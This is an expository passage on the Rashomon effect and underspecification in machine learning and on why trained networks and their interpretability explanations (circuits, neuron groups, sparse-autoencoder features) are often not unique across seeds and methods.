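The two-weight network has no such answer. Each step of gradient descent on R = (1 − w₁·w₂)² changes w₁ in proportion to w₂, and w₂ in proportion to w₁. If the steps are very small, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. Zhao and colleagues review a family of such conserved quantities, which arise from the symmetries of larger networks. A run that starts at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0 keeps the difference of squares at 4 and ends at about 2.06 and 0.49. A run that starts at 0.5 and 0 ends at about 1.06 and 0.94. Both networks compute f = x with zero error. Explaining why the first weight is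 2.06 in one and 1.06 in the other requires knowing where each run began.

This is a form of what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity, and it doesn't settle how well anyone can understand the function that the weights compute. Weight decay would make the answer less arbitrary, since it would pull both runs towards two equal weights just below 1. A run that started at −2 and 0 would still end near −1 and −1, so the starting point would decide the signs. In a large network, the starting weights and the order of the data can also affect which function the network learns, as well as the signs and scales of its weights and the order of its neurons.

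## Different functions that fit the data equally well

Two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions, and XOR already provides an example. The textbook network computes

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

while the network from convex training computes

g = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Both networks classify all four training points correctly, but no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one into the other. The boundary of g consists of the lines x1 − x2 = 0.5 and x1 − x2 = −0.5, which are perpendicular to the boundary lines of f, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5. At (0.5, 0.5), f outputs 1 and g outputs 0, and they disagree on exactly half of the square between the four points. A reader would conclude from f that the output depends on the sum of the inputs, and from g that it depends on their difference.

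### The Rashomon set

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. For a class of models F, a loss L and a chosen margin ε, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where f* is the best model in the class. The two XOR networks are both in the set even when ε is zero.

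Breiman's main example was linear regression. An analyst who wants the best equation with five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and they shared almost no variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the starting weights. He found 32 distinct minima with about the same test error, "each of which gave a different picture".

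Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network, so researchers retrain the network many times and keep the runs that perform about equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set, since it contains only models that the training procedure reaches. The paper measures how many near-optimal models there are and how much they differ in their predictions and in the inputs they rely on. Two models can rely on different inputs and make identical predictions on all the available data.

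### Two features that always agree

Suppose a linear model predicts y as w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example x1 and x2 are equal, and y is their common value x. The squared error on one example is then

(x − w1·x − w2·x)² = x²·(1 − w1 − w2)²

This is a convex function of the weights, and it is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. But at the new input (1, 0), the prediction is w1, so it is 1 if the model puts all its weight on x1, 0 if it puts all its weight on x2, and between 0 and 1 if it divides the weight. If weights can be negative, the prediction can be any real number.

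Non-uniqueness can therefore occur even when the training problem is convex and the model has no hidden layer. More data from the same source would not settle which weights are right, and neither would a test set from that source, because x1 and x2 would be equal there too. Gradient descent always changes the two weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). A very small amount of weight decay would make the solution unique, at about (0.5, 0.5), but that choice comes from the penalty, and the data don't support it over the other solutions.

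Linear models in medicine have this problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. They built 1,000 linear models, each using a different selection of one variant from every linked group. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on other participants. The models' rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated, at 0.135 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

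Even when a model has only two parameters, each with a clear meaning, different values can fit the data equally well. In the standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference, not β or D individually. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow by 0.2 per infected person per day, and β = 0.7 with D = 2 gives the same growth. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

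### Retraining image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases in which the data contain a misleading pattern. In Lipton's pneumonia example, any accurate model would have learned the dangerous link between asthma and low risk. When the procedure is underspecified, retraining may produce a model with a different fault or no fault.

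To test whether networks that fit the data equally well behave differently on altered data, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was about 20 times as large, at 2.4 points. The best models on ordinary images were not reliably the best on the altered ones.

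Individual answers differed much more than the averages. Two of these networks gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. For 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, the figures were 6% and 25%, although these copies differed only in the last stage of their training. ResNet-50 got only 26% of the ObjectNet images right, so some of the disagreement there comes from models being wrong in different ways.

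D'Amour and colleagues found mixed evidence in medical images. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. In two of the copies, confidence matched the true rate of disease about equally well for four types of camera in the training data, but the two differed clearly on a fifth type that was absent from it. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied in accuracy across skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

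### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran a similar experiment on language. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained each one further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

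On the standard test, MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

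Word overlap and real implication are much like x1 and x2 in the linear example. They occur together often enough in ordinary text that a model can score well by relying on either. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation comes from many equally attractive local minima, but the linear example shows that a convex problem can produce such variation too. The models varied mainly on one of the six main HANS categories and were reasonably consistent on the other five.

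A later study connected these differences to barriers in the loss landscape. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that relied on word overlap lie in a different basin of low error from the models that used grammar. Sorting the 100 models by basin gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by their HANS scores.

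Smaller differences between runs may come almost entirely from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with an unlimited supply of test questions was only 0.21. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

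### Whether retraining reproduces the boundary

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) asked in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* how much of a decision boundary reappears when a network is retrained. They took the plane through three randomly chosen training images, as SplineCam's users do, and classified 2,500 points in it with two separately trained networks. The reproducibility score is the share of points on which the two networks agree, averaged over 500 such planes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 by ordinary gradient descent, they report:

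| Architecture | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Most of the boundary therefore reappears, but a substantial part does not. Two ResNet-18 networks that each classify 95% of test images correctly still disagree on 16% of the points in these planes. Most of those points are blends of photographs, which often have no correct label.

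Architecture had a larger effect than the seed. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG drew similar boundaries, while the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer differed from them and from each other. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the last two were also less accurate, and two runs that make more errors can differ on more images. On inputs far from any photograph, the architectures' predictions had little in common. DenseNet, another convolutional network, classified every image of random pixels as a bird, while the vision transformer classified them as frogs or cars.

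Wider convolutional networks had more reproducible boundaries, which counts against the view that extra parameters leave the function less determined. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and varied the width of ResNet-18. Narrow networks could not fit the wrong labels and had simple boundaries that were similar in every run. When a network was just wide enough to fit nearly all the labels, its boundary broke into many small fragments that changed from run to run. At the standard width, more than six times as large, the boundaries were smooth and reproducible again. A wide network can fit the data in many more ways, but training apparently leads to similar functions each time.

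Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A borrower refused by a bank's network needs to know that network's boundary, even if another seed would have given a different one. But when a researcher uses the boundary to learn about borrowers or a disease, any part of it that changes with the seed describes the training run rather than the subject. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives a similar warning about circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. Researchers should not treat a circuit from a model trained on disease data as an account of the disease until they have found it in several retrained models.

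### Language models from different seeds

Few groups can afford to train a large language model several times, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally stable across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where training had briefly gone wrong.

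The answers themselves were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a question with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the same models' probabilities for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

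KL = Σ p(s)·ln( p(s) / p′(s) )

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. If one model gives two tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, and it is zero when the models agree exactly. At first the models became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. When they began to use context they moved apart, even though every one of them was getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models finished training further apart than they began.

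A model may learn an ability in one training run and not in another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, the results fell into two groups. Models in one group scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The average score described neither group. A model three times as large learned the format with every seed.

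*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines similar jumps in the Pythia models, the family that van der Wal and colleagues extended. A model suddenly improved at a task when it learned the attention patterns the task requires, and the seed affected the timing.

Both groups found more consistency in larger models, so these results may overstate the variation in current systems, which can have thousands of times as many parameters. Commercial models still differ, however. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models on two difficult sets of questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, pairs, including some with nearly equal scores, gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. These models came from different developers, so they differed in data and design as well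 as in seed.

Higher accuracy limits this kind of disagreement, because two models can disagree on a question only if at least one of them is wrong. Two models with 97% accuracy can differ on at most 6% of a test. But McCoy's models also agreed on most of their standard test and still differed on HANS.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers argue that separately trained networks are becoming more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations that the input produces at some layer. Vision models and language models have different neurons, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs have similar representations within each model.

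*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes the main measure used by Huh and colleagues, which compares a vision model and a language model on a set of captioned pictures. For each picture-caption pair, they find the k other pairs whose pictures have the closest activations in the vision model, and the k whose captions have the closest activations in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs. If k is 10 and three neighbours match, that pair scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that the score rises as the models get larger.

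Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected the scores for the similarity that would appear by chance if the pictures and captions were shuffled. The trend towards shared neighbours remained, but most of the trend disappeared on several measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. The apparent convergence on those measures had come largely from the models' size.

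*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examined 204 pairs of vision and language models and counted a shared neighbour as a match only if both models placed it at nearly the same distance. Making the tolerance ten times stricter reduced agreement more than sixfold, and under the strictest settings larger models no longer had a clear advantage. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

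Studies have also found common structure in models trained from different random seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token and found that they developed in much the same way in every seed of a given Pythia model. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), models trained from two different seeds learn the same features but store them in different directions, which can be aligned by rotating the activations. Because transformers have a rotation symmetry, we would expect such differences even between models that compute the same function.

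Similar representations may help researchers reuse an explanation of one network on another, but they do not guarantee similar answers. In the linear example, the models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive exactly the same representation, the pair (x1, x2), so each input has the same neighbours in both models. They still give opposite predictions at (1, 0). Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained from different seeds. Simple classifiers could extract parts of speech, names and other linguistic information from each model's activations about equally well, although the models' answers agreed only moderately.

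### When a large Rashomon set contains a simple model

Having many good models may also be an advantage, because one of them may be readable. Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses his own Rashomon effect to argue against him. Semenova, Rudin and Parr had worked out the underlying argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They define the Rashomon ratio as

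volume of the Rashomon set / volume of the whole class of models

The larger this ratio is, the more likely the good models are to include a simple one, provided that simple models are spread throughout the class.

A short calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose every model in the class has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. The simple model closest to the best model f* then has a loss of at most L(f*) + K·δ. If the margin ε is at least K·δ, this simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. This proves that the model exists without finding it, so an analyst knows before searching that a search is worthwhile.

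Without the condition, a large Rashomon set does not guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists. Infinitely many networks compute XOR perfectly, and f and g show how much they can differ, but no linear classifier gets more than three of the four points right. A simple decision tree gets all four right, so whether a simple solution exists depends on which models count as simple.

For small decision trees, researchers can directly calculate the share of models that fit the data well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) did this for trees and linear models on 19 data sets, and found that the share was larger in simpler classes of models. The paper argues that noisy data lead analysts to choose simpler classes, because complex models tend to fit the noise. Good models are more common in those classes, and some may be even simpler.

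Nobody can calculate the Rashomon ratio for a neural network, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule of thumb from Semenova and her colleagues. An analyst runs several very different methods on the same data, such as logistic regression, decision trees and a neural network. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. This often happens with tables of medical or financial records. With photographs and free text, neural networks usually do much better than simple models that work directly on the pixels or words, so the rule gives little reason to expect a readable replacement.

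## Several valid explanations of the same network

Retraining a network can change the function it computes, so networks trained from two seeds may need different explanations. Even a single trained network may have more than one valid explanation. For example, one researcher might find a circuit of neurons and connections that performs a task on its own and passes every test, and a colleague might then find a different circuit that passes the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate can meet a fixed set of standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations are identifiable in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network. They point out that researchers usually assume they are, for instance when they write about discovering "the circuit" for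 a task.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

A mechanistic explanation has to specify both the algorithm and where in the network it runs. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two search strategies, one that starts with the algorithm and one that starts with its location.

In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher looks for a circuit, runs it with the rest of the network removed, and measures how often its answer differs from the full network's. A perfect circuit always gives the same answer as the full network. The researcher then interprets each neuron in the circuit, for example as a logic gate, which takes 0s and 1s and returns 0 or 1. The interpretation has to be consistent. If we convert the earlier neurons' activations into 0s and 1s and apply the gate, we must get the same result as if we let the network compute the next activation and then convert it.

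The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records a neuron's activation. They then run it on another input, the base, with the neuron set to the recorded value, and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

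The two tests can give different results even on the textbook XOR network. Its first neuron, h1, is on when at least one input is on, so we can call it OR. The second, h2, is on only when both inputs are, so we can call it AND. The network outputs 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0. Because AND is never 1 while OR is 0, this is the same as saying that the network outputs 1 exactly when OR and AND differ. Both readings are therefore consistent.

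An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the intervention overwrites h2 with its source value of 1. Since h1 is still 0, the output f = h1 − 2·h2 is −2 and the answer is 0. The first reading correctly predicts 0, while the second predicts 1. Over the 16 pairs of base and source, the first reading has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 for this neuron and the second has 15/16.

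### All the explanations of a small trained network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested only two candidate algorithms. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Neither strategy identified a unique algorithm or a unique location for it in the network.

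The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. In networks trained on a single logic gate, going from two neurons per hidden layer to five raised the number of connections from 10 to 40, the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

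Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the tasks share the same neurons, which leaves fewer spare. The decline was clear up to four gates but not beyond. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but those circuits had so many more interpretations that the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Imperfect training doesn't account for the large number of explanations, since most of them remained after training to a much lower error.

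Méloux's team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons each, three layers of three neurons each, and an output. They couldn't enumerate the circuits in the large early layers, so they examined the small final part and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. If the early layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. So the problem can occur inside a larger network that processes real images, although the part they enumerated was tiny.

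### Circuits in GPT-2 that hardly overlap

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second one after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the task of filling in the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their program searches for a small set of connections that does the task with all others set to zero. They ran it once to find a circuit, then again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

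The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other standard tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Even without the penalty, 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point found circuits for the Mary and John task with just 20 connections in common.

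Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible circuits. Each connection contributes to the model's score for the right name, and 32,500 connections form so many subsets that a great many have nearly the same total contribution. The answer stays the same as long as that total remains on the right side of the threshold. Their proof assumes that the contributions are approximately additive.

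Chen's team also looked for a core set of connections that every circuit needs. The best candidate had three connections, running from the input through the first layer and one attention head to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, and they conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But deleting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, so the three matter as a group.

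### Disjoint groups of neurons

Yavuz's experiments with two-step questions raise the same problem for single neurons. They followed a demonstration by the company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to the *Lion King* question from Scar to Simba. Yavuz found that overwriting 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, while overwriting random neurons never did. But all 12 were rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

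Two subsets with no neuron in common could often each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. They were more common when the model's confidence was low, existing in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's score led by less than four points and 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the four-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

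Simple arithmetic could produce several valid explanations of the same network. Suppose overwriting any one of the 12 neurons lowers the answer's lead by one point. Overwriting any three neurons then removes a lead of 2.5, so four disjoint groups work. Removing a lead of 6.5 takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. The neurons' roles are the same in both cases. Saying that one group produces the answer is then a poor explanation because it singles out one group among many, whereas "these 12 neurons contribute about equally" is accurate and unique.

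Two researchers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same neurons by using different interventions. Zeroing and resampling gave opposite results on Yavuz's neurons for capital cities.

### How often two careful analysts would disagree

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits to do this would produce the same documentation. The test case was again GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the values that replace deleted connections and the measure of a circuit's quality, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen quality threshold.

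A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement giving its size class and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c·(n_c − 1) / (N·(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that produced statement c. If six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

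The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a large circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a small circuit in the late layers, from 28.5%. Requiring everyone to use the same quality measure reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Mahale then removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, which reduced the rate to 27.1%.

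The last figure is the fairest, because analysts who ask for circuits of different sizes are partly answering different questions. But some of the disagreement is between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour, since average accuracy ranged from 51%, about what guessing would give, to 95%, depending on the circuit's size. Mahale tested only one model and one task, so the rates may be different elsewhere.

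### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite another model's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. They are meant to provide better units of explanation than neurons, but the dictionary also comes from a training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two features' weights pointed in nearly the same direction, both for reading the activations and for writing them back.

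For Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the non-convex loss function, which has many local minima. That can't be the full explanation, because those minima could have contained mostly the same features, and Paulo and Belrose say they had expected more overlap. Overlap also depended on the dictionary's design. It was higher when training used a penalty to limit the number of active features than when it allowed a fixed number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask,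 Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 with the penalty and found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. However, they used a looser test, comparing only the directions for writing activations back.

Leask and colleagues mainly studied dictionary size. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary had missed information. But the features in large dictionaries were often combinations of simpler ones. When the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the features themselves, "Einstein" split into parts such as science, fame and Germany. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features, which encourages such combinations. Describing a blue square takes two active features in a dictionary of three colours and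 three shapes, but only one in a dictionary of all nine combinations. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most did so either almost always or almost never. Deleting unstable features, which rarely reappeared, damaged the model's predictions far less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

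The unstable features were also less arbitrary than they seemed. Taken together, those from one dictionary covered nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, but each run divided that region into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and kept the most reproducible ones. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

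### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

One reply to all these results is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may only need to help people predict or control a model's behaviour, and several explanations could do that equally well. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe their dictionaries as useful ways to divide up activations.

The two GPT-2 circuits partly support this reply. Removing either circuit's connections from the model reduced accuracy on the Mary and John task to about 46%, close to guessing. Someone could therefore use either circuit to disable the behaviour, although removing over a thousand connections may damage other abilities.

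However, an explanation's usefulness has to be tested in each situation. Yavuz's groups of neurons worked almost as predictably on rephrased questions. On other two-step questions, overwriting the same neurons typically removed only 9% to 18% of the right answer's lead, compared with more than 150% on the question used to select them.

Some purposes also need more than a useful explanation. A company that documents its system for a regulator has to give a definite account, and an investigator told "early layers" would look in a different place from one told "late layers". Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features might let researchers check that the model will never lie. A dictionary that misses many interpretable features can still help steer the model, but it can't show that a feature is absent.

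### Stricter criteria

Stricter tests may still leave more than one explanation. The simplest way to make the tests stricter is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this often ends in a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal neurons, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does an equally small circuit with only B. Because A and B play identical roles in the network, no general rule of simplicity can separate the two circuits.

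More demanding interventions settle this case. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the network returns 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both neurons remains, so the correct explanation is larger than the smallest sufficient one.

Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's output also makes them more similar, but it doesn't narrow them to a single answer and can make them worse at the task. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required only the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required the circuits to match the probabilities of all possible next tokens, the overlap rose to 34%. On a code-completion task, the overlap rose from 11% to 34%, but average accuracy fell from 99.8% to 88.3%.

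Interchange interventions are a strict test, yet 159 mappings passed them perfectly in Méloux's XOR network. Each test changed the neurons for only one variable. Changing several variables together might eliminate more mappings, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

### Different descriptions of the same computation

Explanations may also differ without contradicting each other. In the textbook XOR network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and it also detects whether at least one is on. The second description follows from the first but is less detailed.

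Many of Méloux and colleagues' interpretations seem to differ in this way. Their paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. Together, these give only six different sets of values to the circuit's neurons on the four inputs. Interpretations that share a set differ only in what a gate would return for a combination of values it never receives, like the two readings of the textbook network's output.

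The six come from different cut-offs between 0 and 1. One neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on and lowest when both are. A high cut-off turns this into "neither input is on", and a low one into "the inputs are not both on". Reporting the three levels would cover both. The same is true of the circuit's other intermediate neurons, so for this circuit, describing the levels replaces all 24 interpretations.

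That doesn't solve the whole problem. The second network had 59 perfect circuits, each with a different set of connections. Some of these may differ only in connections that have no effect, since adding one to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But the two GPT-2 circuits share too few connections to differ only in this way. They also use the layers differently, and most of the connections they share are in the early layers.

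Mahale tested whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism, in which case they should get the same examples right and wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's κ = 0.015). The test is less informative for the best circuits. Two circuits with 95% accuracy agree on about 90% of examples even if their errors are unrelated, so a low κ shows only that their few errors fall on different examples.

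The sparse autoencoder results fit this reply better. Autoencoders trained with different seeds often divide the same region of activation space differently, and dictionaries of different sizes describe it in more or less detail. A claim about the whole region can still be reproducible, even though no single set of features should be called the model's true concepts.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

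*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and take the usual precautions. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for chance findings.

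Under this proposal, researchers first declare which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would return if a certain neuron were forced to 1. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

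where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore, such as the order of neurons. If several tie, they should report all of them. When a perfect explanation exists, adding questions can only rule out rivals, so nobody can achieve uniqueness by asking less.

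The proposal also calls for comparing each finding with what the same method finds in networks that have random weights. Suppose an analysis scores T on the real network, and researchers repeat it on B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. At every layer of BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer of the trained model did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better. Much of what the probes detected was therefore already available from the words, and BERT's training had added less than the comparison with guessing would suggest.

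These comparisons can expose an explanation that would fit almost any network, but they can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained one. In Mahale's results, with circuit size held fixed and left out of the statement, randomly chosen circuits gave conflicting statements 38% of the time, compared with 27% for circuits found by a search. The searches had found something real about GPT-2, but more than a quarter of the pairs still gave conflicting accounts of which layers were responsible.

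## Comparison with decision trees, rules and logic

Researchers wrote all the competing explanations of networks after training, and then had to test them. A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because the trained model already consists of conditions and answers. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with this one:

- If the borrower missed three or more payments, predict default.
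- Otherwise, if debts exceed 60% of income, predict default.
- Otherwise, predict repayment.

This is a rule list, in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not. It can be drawn as a tree with two questions and three end points, called leaves.

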